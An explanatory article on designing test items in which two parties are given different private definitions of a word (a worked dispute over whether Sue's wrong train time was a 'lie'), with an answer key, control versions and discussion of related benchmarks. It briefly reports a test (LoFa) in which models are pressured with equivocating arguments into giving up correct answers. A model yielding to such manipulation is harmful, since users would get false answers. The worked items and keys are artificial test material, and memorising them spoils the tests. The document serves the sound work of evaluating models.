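# Testing language models on disputes with planted differences in meaning

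## Verbal disputes and why a test would plant one

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about a subject that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. The parties accept the same facts but mistake their different uses of the word for a difference of opinion. A substantive dispute is about the subject itself and remains when the parties agree on their words. Philosophers care about the distinction because much of their own arguing may be verbal. It also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now ask them to read contracts, manuals and online discussions. To find out whether a model can recognise a verbal dispute, a tester can give two parties different definitions of the same word, let them argue, and ask the model what has gone wrong.

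The standard example of a verbal dispute comes from the philosopher William James, in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). James found a camping party arguing about an imaginary squirrel that clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other side. The man runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves just as fast in the opposite direction and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel.

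The campers had split evenly and wanted James to break the tie. He told them that the answer depended on what they meant by "go round". It can mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and then north again, which the man does. It can also mean being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, which the man does not do because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him. James thought that the campers had nothing left to argue about once they distinguished the two senses. Most of them agreed, but one or two called his answer a "shuffling evasion" and said that they had meant plain English "round".

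### What makes a dispute verbal

Much of the recent literature starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's account in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He points out that no sentence is verbal or substantive by itself. A dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel" may be verbal if the parties agree about how the man and the animal moved. It is substantive if they agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. A test item therefore has to specify what the parties believe as well as what they say.

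Chalmers first considers a definitional criterion. Suppose one party asserts a sentence S and the other rejects it, and S is equivalent by definition to S₁ for one party and to S₂ for the other. The dispute is verbal if the parties agree on whether S₁ is true and on whether S₂ is true. In the squirrel case, S₁ describes the compass positions and S₂ describes the front, sides and back of the animal. Every camper would accept S₁ and reject S₂. The equivalence has to hold by definition, because a looser criterion would count too many disputes as verbal. A contested theorem, if true, is necessarily equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, on which everybody agrees, but nobody would call the argument over the theorem verbal for that reason.

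Chalmers accepts that meeting this criterion is enough to make a dispute verbal, as long as the agreement about S₁ and S₂ is not itself a misunderstanding, but he denies that a dispute must meet it to be verbal. His example is Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while accepting everything the naturalist Linnaeus reported about its lungs and warm blood. The two men can agree on every fact about whales and disagree only about whether outward likeness or biology determines what counts as a "fish". But neither has to have a definition of "fish", so there may be no S₁ and S₂ to compare.

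Another common proposal uses propositions, the claims that sentences express, instead of definitions. A dispute is verbal if a sentence S expresses the proposition p for one party and q for the other, one asserts p, the other denies q, and both accept that p is true and q is false. This misses some verbal disputes, because people usually intend their words to mean whatever they mean in their community. Cohnitz, in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020), repeats an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German who speaks good English replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks "billion" means 10¹², as *Billion* does in German, when in English it means 10⁹. Both intend the ordinary English meaning, so the German has denied what the American asserted, and he is wrong. Yet they do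 not disagree about the size of the world's population. Chalmers makes the same point with a squirrel case in which all the campers defer to common usage but some are mistaken about what it is.

Chalmers's own definition is broader. A dispute over S is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and the dispute over S arises "wholly in virtue of" that disagreement. This covers the disputes about the squirrel, the whale and the billion. The disagreement about meaning has to explain the dispute in a fairly strict sense, and merely causing it is not enough. If two people quarrel about a word, come to dislike each other, and then contradict each other about everything out of spite, the quarrel has caused their later disputes, but those disputes are not verbal. As a rough check, one can ask whether the parties would agree about S if they agreed on the meaning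 of T and were reasonable. The slides for his talk *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* contrast "Pluto is a planet" with "Oswald killed Kennedy". People who agree on what "planet" means will agree about Pluto, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about Oswald.

"Meaning" here cannot just be the list of things a word applies to. Two people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer would list different people as murderers, but may still mean the same thing by "murderer".

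Other philosophers have criticized this definition. Koch, in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (2025), reports two of their objections. The definition credits speakers with opinions about the meanings of their words that they may not have, and it relies on an "in virtue of" relation that nobody has made very clear. Cohnitz adds developmental evidence that children learn to use words before they can make judgments about them, which makes it doubtful that beliefs about meaning lie behind every use of a word. Carrie Jenkins's definition, which Miller quotes in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (2022), requires only "divergent uses" of some piece of language and the absence of real disagreement about the subject.

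This quarrel matters less to someone who builds a test. If the author writes down a definition for each party and also writes down that they agree on the relevant facts, the item meets even the narrow definitional criterion. Both are necessary, because parties with different definitions may also disagree about the facts, and then their dispute is only partly verbal. Suppose one camper uses the compass sense of "go round", another uses the front-and-back sense, and the second camper also believes the man gave up halfway. Explaining the two senses to them would help, but they would still disagree about how far he ran.

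A difference in meaning can also make people seem to agree when they don't, which Chalmers mentions briefly and calls verbal agreement. In Koch's example, two prime ministers discuss events in a third country. One approves of the events and says that they call for "a strong signal", meaning economic benefits. The other disapproves, takes her to mean sanctions, and agrees. Koch argues that such cases are harder to catch than verbal disputes. People who think they disagree will usually stop and talk, which gives them a fair chance of finding the misunderstanding, while people who think they agree go ahead and act.

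### The method of elimination

People often find it hard to say what they mean by a word, and harder to say whether someone else means the same thing. Chalmers therefore recommends a procedure he calls the method of elimination, which avoids the question. When a dispute over S may be verbal with respect to the term T, the method works as follows:

1. Ban the term T, together with any undisputed synonyms.
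2. Look for a sentence S′ in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree. This disagreement must itself be substantive, and it must be part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute over S was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, conclude that the dispute was verbal, unless the language has run out of words for stating it.

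A residual dispute is a disagreement that the parties can still state under the ban. If the people arguing about Simpson can't use "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he cut his ex-wife's neck with a knife. If the campers in James's squirrel example can't use "go round", they can only report where the man stood at each moment, and they all agree on that. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet looks similar to the squirrel case, because without "planet" it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself on which the two sides differ.

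The second step needs care because nearly any two people disagree about something. Chalmers's working rule is that a dispute over S′ is part of the dispute over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead the parties to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. The rule wrongly includes a few cases. For example, the two sides on Pluto might disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful to science. Settling that could well settle the dispute about Pluto, but Chalmers excludes such cases because it would do so only by settling what to call a planet. When it is unclear whether the residual dispute is itself verbal, one repeats the procedure on the words of S′.

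The same idea circulates outside academic philosophy. Yudkowsky, in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), takes it from a party game in which players must describe a thing without saying its name. Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it does not. When "sound" is banned, Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it causes no auditory experience, and they no longer contradict each other. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one. He also applies the method to agreement that may be only verbal. If a group of futurists is asked whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years, he suggests, at least half may say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they are then asked to describe what they expect to see without using the term, they may turn out to expect very different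 things.

Chalmers's method uses clear cases to help with unclear ones. He does not claim that it is mechanical. It also cannot define a verbal dispute, because its second step already relies on telling a substantive disagreement from a verbal one.

The third step has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall" and that word were banned, nobody could state a disagreement about anyone's height, although the disagreement might be real. English is richer, but he thinks it also runs out of words in a few places. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether some act is right. If "right" is banned, they will argue about what one ought to do. If "ought" and every other moral word are banned too, they may agree on all the non-moral facts about the act and have no way left to state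 their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that no simpler terms can clarify a dispute about it, so he does not conclude that their dispute was verbal. He treats "Mice are conscious" in the same way. Most words do not express such basic concepts. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without the word "car" or its synonyms, and still disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is about a word.

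This gives an author a reason to prefer some key terms to others. The key term is the word or phrase that the parties use in different senses. If it is "car" or "planet", the absence of a residual dispute is good evidence that the item is what the author intended, but if it is "ought" or "conscious", the dispute may still be substantive.

Many philosophical arguments have the form "What is X?" For these, Chalmers has a special case of the method, which he calls the subscript gambit. In the gambit, two parties who give different answers stop using the term "X" and use two new terms instead, X₁ and X₂, each defined as one party's answer. They then check whether they disagree about anything involving X₁ or X₂ that would help to settle the original argument.

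His examples include free will, physicalism and the justification of beliefs. In the last, one philosopher holds that a belief is justified if it rests rationally on evidence available to the believer (justified₁). Another holds that it is justified if it comes from a method that tends to lead to the truth (justified₂). They may well agree that the believer has good reasons for a justified₁ belief, and that a justified₂ belief is likely to be correct. If they agree on all such points, their argument was very probably verbal. If they disagree about some property of justified₁ beliefs, they now have a clearer question to argue about.

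The parties can object that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* justification. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what is at stake in this further question, apart from facts about how people use the word. In a later chapter, also titled *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers suggests that anyone who refuses to call such disputes verbal can call them "schmerbal" and carry on.

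An author who assigns each party a definition has in effect already supplied the subscripts. It is then fairly easy to write down what both parties believe about X₁ and X₂ and check that no dispute remains.

### Why build a dispute when there are so many already

A tester could avoid that trouble by collecting real disputes and asking a model which of them are verbal, but the answers would be hard to mark. According to Chalmers, people have diagnosed almost every philosophical dispute as verbal at one time or another, and the diagnoses are themselves disputed. Eli Hirsch holds that many arguments about which objects exist, such as whether there are tables or only particles arranged as tables, are verbal. Theodore Sider replies that they depend on an especially fundamental sense of "there is". A tester who marked such an argument as verbal would be taking Hirsch's side, and a model that called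 it substantive might just agree with Sider. Philosophers also disagree about whether questions about consciousness are substantive. Daniel Dennett argued that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks that a substantive question remains. Some philosophers doubt that disputes in their field fit these definitions at all. Even the squirrel dispute had dissenters, and nobody can now ask them what they meant.

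Ordinary conversation raises a different problem, because people who misunderstand each other have not noticed it, and the transcript may contain no sign of what each of them meant. In *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues studied work conversations that end in apparent agreement although the participants have understood different things. They concluded that the full set of hidden disagreements cannot be recovered from naturally occurring transcripts, so they decided what the participants would misunderstand before generating the dialogue. Their dialogues contain verbal agreements rather than a dispute like that of James's campers, but the same reasoning applies. A planted mismatch is a difference in meaning or knowledge that an author puts into a dialogue and records in the answer key. The author therefore knows what caused the trouble and can mark a model's diagnosis without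 first settling a metaphysical question.

The author knows which differences were planted, but a person or model writing the dialogue can introduce others. When a question to the participants reveals a genuine divergence that nobody planted, Liu and colleagues count it separately and leave it out of the main score. Unplanned differences are harder to deal with in a dispute, since a stray disagreement about the facts would make a verbal dispute only partly verbal and the recorded answer wrong.

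Much of the research on such misunderstandings uses the concept of common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation share and know that they share. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Common Ground in Pragmatics" (2024) gives an example. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town, both men know it, but neither knows that the other knows. If she sends one message to both, her visit becomes common ground between them. In the simplest version based on belief, which Stalnaker describes in *Common Ground* (2002), everyone in the group believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A speaker can be wrong about what is common ground. Koch observes that the parties to a verbal dispute may have more in common than they think, because each would accept what the other really meant, while the parties to a verbal agreement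 have less in common than they think.

Miller gives an example based on an evening in a Dublin pub in 2016. A group at a long table is talking about American election results, and the conversation splits in two. In a lull, Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote. Evan, at the other end, says it was 69.8%, and they argue. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan means the Hawaiian one, and both figures are right. Each would accept the other's figure as soon as he heard which state it was for.

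Suppose a language model reads a transcript of this argument as an overhearer, someone who reads or hears a conversation without taking part in it. A test can check whether the model does three things. It should notice that Aidan and Evan are talking about different things, though they seem to be arguing about a number. It should identify the term responsible, which is "the election" rather than, for example, "won". And it should propose a repair, such as asking each of them which state they mean.

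A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might suspect a misunderstanding but blame the wrong word, or find the right word and still declare Aidan the winner. Noticing seems to be a separate skill, since *When Local Definitions Are Missing (2026)* describes a contract question that a language model gets wrong until it sees the contract's definition. The right repair also varies with the case. James separated two senses, either of which would have served the campers, whereas the German who misread "billion" needs someone to tell him what the English word means.

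## Writing a dispute in which each party has its own definition

An author who plants a difference in meaning has to settle the facts and definitions before the parties speak. No published test appears to give each party in a dispute a private definition and then ask a model what has gone wrong, although several do part of this.

### The order of work

An assigned definition is the definition of the key term that the author privately gives to one party. The work goes in this order:

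1. Fix the facts. Write down everything that happened and bears on the argument, and decide that both parties know it.
2. Choose a key term and a sentence S that contains it. The parties will argue about S.
3. Write the two assigned definitions. Given the facts, one must make S true and the other must make it false.
4. Ban the key term and check that the parties agree on every relevant fact they can still state.
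5. Write the dialogue. Each party may say only what the facts and its own definition would lead it to say.
6. Record the answer key.

Step 3 supplies the S₁ and S₂ of Chalmers's definitional criterion. S₁ uses the definition of the party who accepts S, and S₂ uses the other party's, so both parties should accept S₁ and reject S₂. Step 4 applies his method of elimination while the author can still change the item.

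People who quarrel convincingly tend to disagree about several things at once. Starting with a lively dialogue and working backwards to the definitions would be easier, but the author would then have to decide which of those disagreements mattered.

### A worked item

Chalmers sketches a case that suits this procedure, in which Sue says something false without believing it to be false. One person says that she lied and another says that she didn't, although they agree about what she said, what she believed and how to judge her morally. Adding a train timetable makes this a complete test item. The item is only an illustration, and nobody has reported how models do on it.

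Sue tells her friend Tom that his train leaves at nine the next morning. She has looked it up and believes it, but her timetable is last year's and the train leaves at ten. Tom waits on the platform for an hour. Anna and Ben, who are friends of both, know all of this. They also agree that anyone could have made the mistake and that Sue is not to blame.

The key term is "lie", and the disputed sentence is "What Sue told Tom was a lie." Anna uses "lie" to mean any false statement, while Ben uses it to mean a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

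"Sue lied" would be a more natural sentence to argue about, but it would spoil the item because Anna would be misusing the verb. Merriam-Webster defines lying, when a person does it, as making an untrue statement "with intent to deceive". The noun "lie" has a second sense, an untrue statement whether or not the speaker believes it. Dictionary.com also lists this sense and gives the example of history books full of lies. With the noun, both parties can be speaking correct English. In Chalmers's own version, the person who says "Sue lied" is mistaken about the word and later corrects himself. Anna and Ben instead need someone to separate the two senses.

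Ben's definition is simpler than most people's. Merriam-Webster's main sense of "lie" includes an intention to deceive, and Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, discusses philosophers who hold that a lie must also be false. Sue believed what she said, so neither condition would change Ben's verdict, and the author can leave both out.

The two definitions give these verdicts:

| The statement is | The speaker believes it is | Anna | Ben |
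|---|---|---|---|
| false | true (Sue's case) | a lie | not a lie |
| false | false | a lie | a lie |
| true | false | not a lie | a lie |
| true | true | not a lie | not a lie |

Here S₁ is "What Sue told Tom was false", which Anna and Ben both accept. S₂ is "Sue believed that what she told Tom was false", which they both reject. Anna therefore accepts the disputed sentence and Ben rejects it, but they agree about the train and Sue's beliefs.

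With "lie" and "liar" banned, Anna and Ben can still be asked whether Sue should have checked the date on the timetable, whether she owes Tom an apology, and whether he should trust her next time. The author has to have them give the same answer to each question. The moral questions matter most, because "lie" is usually an accusation. A quarrel about whether Sue was careless would not strictly be part of the dispute over S, since neither definition mentions care. But someone who reads only the transcript doesn't know the definitions, and could reasonably conclude that Anna and Ben disagree about how badly Sue behaved.

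The dialogue can then be short. Anna begins, "What Sue told Tom about the train was a lie." "No, it wasn't," says Ben. "She'd looked it up." Anna replies, "In last year's timetable. She told him nine and it left at ten." "I know it left at ten," says Ben. "She was as surprised as he was." "I'm sure she was, and I don't blame her," says Anna. "It was still a lie." Ben answers, "It wasn't a lie. She really thought it was nine."

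In the fourth turn, Ben grants that the train left at ten. In the fifth, Anna grants that Sue was sincere and says she doesn't blame her. They now agree on every fact that could settle the matter, but they still disagree. The reasons they give are the clue to their definitions, since Anna always appeals to when the train left and Ben always appeals to what Sue thought.

Neither of them stops to ask what the other means. That would be odd in a long conversation, but this one takes about half a minute. People stop to repair some trouble in a conversation roughly once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian (2026) cites in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*.

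The answer key for the item looks like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Wholly verbal dispute |
| Key term | "lie" |
| Assigned definitions | Anna: any false statement. Ben: a statement that the speaker believes to be false |
| Verdicts on "What Sue told Tom was a lie" | Anna accepts it, Ben rejects it |
| Shared beliefs | The statement was false; Sue believed it; she is not to blame |
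| Residual dispute | None |
| Evidence in the dialogue | Ben's concession in turn 4, Anna's in turn 5, and the reasons each of them gives |
| Repairs that work | Ask both whether an honest mistake can be a lie, or have them use "false" and "insincere" instead |
| Repairs that fail | Check the timetable; ask Sue what she believed; declare one of them right and stop there |

The failed repairs belong in the key because they would be good advice in other disputes. If Ben thought that the train had left at nine, checking the timetable would be the right repair. Slightly altered versions of the item can test whether a model can tell the two disputes apart. Abbaschian's coding manual takes a similar precaution. It covers eleven ways that misunderstandings arise, grow or escape notice, and for each one it lists observable signs, cases to exclude, and a test that separates it from the most similar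 one.

The last entry needs some judgment. A model might correctly point out that Ben uses "lie" in its more usual sense. The key should list that remark as acceptable if the model also explains that Anna and Ben agree about what happened.

### Ordinary, redefined and invented words

An ordinary word like "lie" makes for a natural dialogue, and the author can look up whether people use it in both senses. But a model has already learned what the word usually means. Most English speakers would agree with Ben that an honest mistake isn't a lie, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. If it answers that Anna is wrong, the tester can't easily tell whether it missed the difference in meaning or recognized it and applied Ben's definition anyway.

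Words that depend on a standard of comparison cause less of this trouble. Chalmers imagines one person saying that the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another saying that he is not, meaning not tall for a basketball player. Any competent speaker could use either standard. For a similar reason, Allen and Groth (2025) want to include words such as "tall" and "fast" in the test they propose in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, which covers disagreements between language models and databases of facts.

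Words like "torture" and "terrorism" are riskier, because a lot can depend on whether people apply them to an act. Chalmers points out that their associations give a community practical reasons to care what the words cover. Two people might know that they define "torture" differently and still argue over whose definition should be used. That dispute would be real, so the key would be wrong to record no residual dispute. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025), in *Potentially Problematic Word Usages and How to Detect Them*, survey research that could help to find words likely to cause misunderstandings, but they warn that it is partly subjective which words cause trouble.

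An author can also give a familiar word a special meaning. Contracts and manuals often do this, and *When Local Definitions Are Missing* mentions technical manuals that give "pool" or "position" a precise scope of their own. Suppose one railway office calls a train "late" if it is more than one minute behind the timetable, and another only if it is more than ten minutes behind. The two offices will disagree about whether a train six minutes behind was late. Each has an obvious reason for its definition, and such reasons are harder to arrange when the disputed word is "lie".

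The model may slip back into the usual meaning of the word. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* uses 1,244 human-written questions, each starting with a new meaning for a word, to check whether models can follow a new definition at all. The author of a dispute can run a similar check by giving the model each office's definition and asking whether the six-minute train was late. If the model fails this check, its score on the dispute would mean little.

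Invented words prevent the model from relying on prior knowledge of a term. If two people argue about whether a certain shell is a "dax", the model can learn about the word only from the dialogue. But it could also find the key term every time by picking the one word it has never seen. The author can make this harder by adding other invented words that both parties use in the same way. Even then, "dax" has no established meaning in a wider community, so nobody can be mistaken about it in the way that the German speaker was mistaken about "billion".

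### How much of the definitions the transcript shows

The same dispute can be easy or impossible to diagnose, depending on what reaches the page.

At one extreme, the parties state their definitions. Anna might say, "A lie is just something that isn't true," and Ben might say, "It's only a lie if you know it's false." The model then only has to compare two sentences. But Anna and Ben hear those sentences too, so it is hard to explain why they keep arguing. They may also start to argue about the definitions. Chalmers distinguishes explicitly verbal disputes, in which the parties openly argue about a word, from implicitly verbal ones, in which they seem to be arguing about the world. Once Anna and Ben argue about what "lie" means in English, their dispute is explicitly verbal, and perhaps they really disagree about usage.

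A cleaner way to reveal the definitions is to leave the dialogue unchanged and show the model each party's private notes. Liu and colleagues did something like this with their dialogues in which the speakers appear to agree. They measured F1, which combines the share of planted mismatches a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% with only the transcript and the speakers' public profiles, and 82.0% when it could also read their private goals and assumptions. Most of its difficulty therefore lay in working out what the speakers had in mind. Running the train item with and without notes would show whether the same is true of disputes.

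The parties can also reveal their definitions through their verdicts on cases, without stating them. Sue's case alone leaves some doubt, because Anna might just be stricter than Ben about what people say, or more annoyed with Sue. A second case can settle this. Suppose Tom's brother Max tries to send him to the wrong platform as a joke, but the railway has moved the train there without Max's knowledge, so what he said is true. Ben calls this a lie and Anna doesn't. Ben is now the accuser, so strictness can't explain the difference, but the two definitions can.

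Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, use only verdicts and no definitions. They planted different meanings in two copies of a small language model by training each on 150 examples with a different pattern of labels. The six words came from content moderation and included "harmful", "spam" and "benign". They then gave both copies the same scenarios and counted how often one applied a word and the other refused to. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed as safe for the copies to share.

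This method treats the pattern of verdicts as the meaning of the word. If one copy misreads a scenario, the result looks the same as a difference in meaning. An author who wants a verbal dispute needs to rule this out, so Anna and Ben should make it clear that they agree on the facts of each case as well as give their verdicts.

It is also much easier to show from verdicts that two people mean different things by a word than that they mean the same thing. In their simulations, Schoenegger and colleagues let a word pass only if they could be 95% confident that the true rate of contradiction was at most 5%. When k cases produce no contradiction, their formula puts the upper limit on that rate at z²/(k + z²), where z is about 1.645. It takes 52 such cases to bring the limit below 5%, which is more than a short dialogue has room for. Two well-chosen cases can show that Anna and Ben use "lie"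 differently, but the dialogue's writer has to stipulate that they use "train", "told" and every other word alike.

At the other extreme, the transcript has no trace of the definitions. Anna says, "It was a lie," Ben says, "No, it wasn't," and they repeat themselves. This fits the planted story, but it would also fit if Ben thought the train left at nine and Anna thought Sue knew the right time. It would be unfair for the answer key to require the diagnosis "verbal dispute" here, because a model could only guess it. The best answer is that one can't tell yet, followed by a question that would help settle it, such as what Anna and Ben each think happened. Such items are still worth writing, because real transcripts often contain no more than this and a model should ask when it can't tell.

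### The role of the model and the wording of the prompt

In the simplest setup, the model reads the finished dialogue as an overhearer. Every model gets the same transcript, so the author needs to check it only once and the scores are easy to compare. But the model can't ask Anna questions, so this role works best when the transcript contains enough evidence to settle the matter.

The model can also take part in the dispute, playing Ben with Ben's definition and arguing with Anna. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and it tests whether a model notices a mismatch in its own conversation. But somebody then has to write Anna's lines to fit whatever the model says, and the model may start using its own idea of a lie instead of Ben's definition. Having a person play Anna could also affect the results. Abbaschian cites evidence that people are less likely to start clearing up a misunderstanding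 when they know they are talking to a machine.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a related test, LoFa, in *Truth or Sophistry?* It begins with factual questions that the model answers correctly. If the model doesn't give in when the tester merely asserts a wrong answer, it faces up to three arguments for that answer, all built on the same fallacy. One of the ten fallacies is equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning during an argument. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-405B avoided the wrong answer through all three equivocating arguments only 19% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so 92% of the time. Both models are now old. LoFa measures whether a model gives in, and a model can hold out without noticing which word has shifted, so a high score would not show that it could explain how Anna and Ben are using a word differently.

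A mediator hears both sides and can ask each party a probe question separately, which reveals a hidden mismatch if their answers differ. For example, when asked "If someone passes on a wrong time in good faith, is that a lie?", Anna will say yes and Ben will say no. This role suits transcripts that show no trace of the definitions, but it takes more work to set up because someone has to answer for Anna and Ben. If another model plays them, it has to apply the assigned definitions consistently, even to cases the author never thought of.

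The wording of the prompt matters as much as the role. "Are Anna and Ben using a word in different senses?" reveals most of the diagnosis, so the model only has to find the word. "Why do Anna and Ben disagree?" is more open. "Anna and Ben keep arguing about this. Can you help?" doesn't mention definitions and is probably the closest to what a real user would write.

The request for help is harder to mark. A model may reply that both of them have a point and should let the matter rest, which is kind and even true but doesn't show that the model has identified the two senses of "lie". The key therefore has to specify what counts as identifying them. For the train item, it could fairly require the answer to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood and connect the difference to the word "lie". Using both the leading question and the request for help on the same item is worth the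 extra work, because a model that succeeds only with the leading question can compare two senses once somebody suggests it, but doesn't look for them otherwise.

### How items go wrong

An author can follow all six steps and still give a party a definition that no competent speaker would hold. Suppose Anna's definition of a lie were "any statement about trains". The two parties would still agree on the facts, and their definitions would still lead them to disagree about whether Sue lied. But a model that answered "Anna doesn't know what a lie is" would be right, so the item would test only whether the model can spot a speaker who misunderstands a word.

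Liu and colleagues checked their planted mismatches by asking whether each interpretation was concrete, clearly different from the other, and natural for someone in that person's role. Anna's definition easily meets the first two criteria but is weaker on the third, because people rarely call a friend's honest mistake a lie and then add that they don't blame her. Making Anna a historian would help. Merriam-Webster illustrates her sense of the noun with historical records that contain "numerous lies", and someone who works with such records every day might well use the word the same way when talking about Sue.

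Another common failure is a dialogue that gives away the answer, such as one in which a party asks "What do you mean by 'lie'?" Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025), in *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, study real conversations in which someone questions a word and the speakers then discuss its meaning. Their data contain 404 of these negotiations, from phone calls, other recorded speech and arguments on Reddit. The phrases that most often signalled a negotiation were variants of "you mean", "can you define" and "definition of".

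In real talk, phrases like "you mean" are a poor guide, because people also use them when they are asking about something else. A baseline that relied on such phrases reached an F1 of only about 12%. But in a small set of scripted disputes, a model could get every item right without understanding any of them if Ben says "you mean" only in the verbal disputes. The author should search the finished dialogues for these phrases and remove them or use them equally often in disputes with other causes.

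The opposite mistake is to hide the mismatch from everyone, including the model. For their own dialogues, Liu and colleagues ask whether the other speaker would naturally miss the mismatch, and they don't mind if an outside reader could find it. The same rule suits a dispute. Ben should have no particular reason to wonder what Anna means by "lie", but a careful reader should be able to see that neither of them is answering the other's reasons.

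An unplanned factual disagreement is the hardest failure to notice, because people naturally bring in new facts when they argue. If Anna had answered "She'd looked it up" with "No, she hadn't", the key would be wrong. Even a denial that doesn't bear on the definitions can mislead a reader.

Allen and Groth's results show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a disagreement is about the meaning of words. They had nine language models judge whether each of 250 facts from the database Wikidata was true, with a Wikipedia text as evidence. GPT-4o then used the models' reasons to classify whether any disagreement with the database was about meaning. Depending on the model, it found such disagreements for between 4% and 26% of the facts. In one case, Wikidata lists sugar as a material that chocolate is made from, and the model rejected this because sugar is not a primary ingredient. Allen and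 Groth count this as a disagreement about what "made from" means. But the model also gave the reason that the text never mentions sugar as a material of chocolate, which could be a simple misreading. Allen and Groth accept that GPT-4o may have mistaken other errors for disagreements about meaning, and they call for human annotators and for clear cases without any such disagreement.

Someone writing a planted dispute is in a better position, because the facts and the definitions are already on paper. The writer can check whether the other party would accept everything in each line apart from the key term. It also helps to reread the dialogue with Anna using Ben's definition. She should now have no reason to say her first line. If she still has one, something other than the definition is causing the disagreement, and the writer has to find it and remove it.

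## Adding disputes that are not verbal

Suppose a test contains 100 disputes, all of them verbal like the one about Sue's timetable. A model that always answers "They mean different things by the word" will get full marks without reading any of them. This answer sounds plausible for almost any argument, because most arguments contain a word that someone could define more carefully. Chalmers points out that settling the meaning of "murderer" or distinguishing its senses is unlikely to resolve the dispute about O.J. Simpson, yet a model could still say that the two sides mean different things by the word.

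The mistake can also do harm. If Anna suspects that Sue gave Tom the wrong time on purpose, telling Anna that she and Ben are only arguing about a word distracts them from a real question about their friend.

A test therefore needs control disputes, which look like verbal disputes but have a different known cause.

### Four versions of the train dispute

An author can make controls from the train item by varying the definitions and the beliefs separately. In every version, Anna and Ben both know that the train left at ten. Ben always thinks Sue was sincere and keeps his definition of "lie" (a statement that the speaker believes to be false). Anna either keeps her own definition (any false statement) or shares Ben's. She also either agrees that Sue was sincere or thinks that Sue had seen the new timetable and said nine because Tom is always late.

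| | Both think Sue was sincere | Anna thinks Sue knew the right time, Ben thinks she was sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | Anna: a lie. Ben: not a lie. **Verbal dispute** | Anna: a lie. Ben: not a lie. **Partly verbal dispute** |
| Same definition (Ben's) | Both: not a lie. **No dispute** | Anna: a lie. Ben: not a lie. **Substantive dispute** |

Anna and Ben give the same pair of verdicts in three of the four versions, so a model can't find the answer from the verdicts alone.

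In the substantive version, the correct answer is that Anna and Ben disagree about whether Sue knew when the train left. They can still state this disagreement without the word "lie". The right repair is to ask Sue which timetable she used, though that question would have been useless in the original item. Asking Anna and Ben what they mean by "lie" would only show that they mean the same thing.

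The correct answer to the partly verbal version has to mention both the difference in meaning and the factual disagreement. If Sue proves that she was sincere, Anna will still call her statement a lie, because it was false. If Anna adopts Ben's definition, she and Ben will still disagree about what Sue knew. A model that calls this dispute simply verbal or simply substantive is therefore half right. The simplest solution is to mark these items separately and leave them out of any score based on a choice between verbal and substantive.

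The disputed fact has to matter under the shared definition. If Anna and Ben both used Anna's definition, they would both call the statement a lie whatever Sue knew. To get a substantive dispute with that definition, the author could have Ben believe that the train left at nine and that Tom missed it. This second control is worth writing because otherwise every substantive version would be about Sue's state of mind, and a model could learn to look for that.

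Different definitions can also give the same verdict. Suppose Sue knew that the train left at ten, and Anna and Ben both know this. Anna calls the statement a lie because it was false, and Ben calls it a lie because Sue didn't believe it. The correct answer is that there is no dispute, although they use the word differently. This control is especially useful when the model can read the parties' private notes, since it could otherwise report a verbal dispute whenever two definitions don't match. The agreement is genuine because Anna and Ben would still agree if they shared either definition, but Koch's two prime ministers would stop agreeing once they explained what they meant by "a strong signal".

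### Making the controls look alike

If the verbal disputes are short and friendly and the substantive ones are long and angry, a model can sort them by style. The safest way to prevent this is to create each substantive dispute by editing a verbal one as little as possible.

The substantive version of the train dialogue changes only two of the six lines, both of them Anna's. "In last year's timetable. She told him nine and it left at ten" becomes "In this year's timetable. She told him nine and knew it was ten." Her last line, "I'm sure she was, and I don't blame her. It was still a lie," becomes "Well, he's always late, and I don't blame her. It was still a lie." The two dialogues have the same number of words, and Anna is equally forgiving in both, although in the substantive version she thinks Sue misled Tom deliberately.

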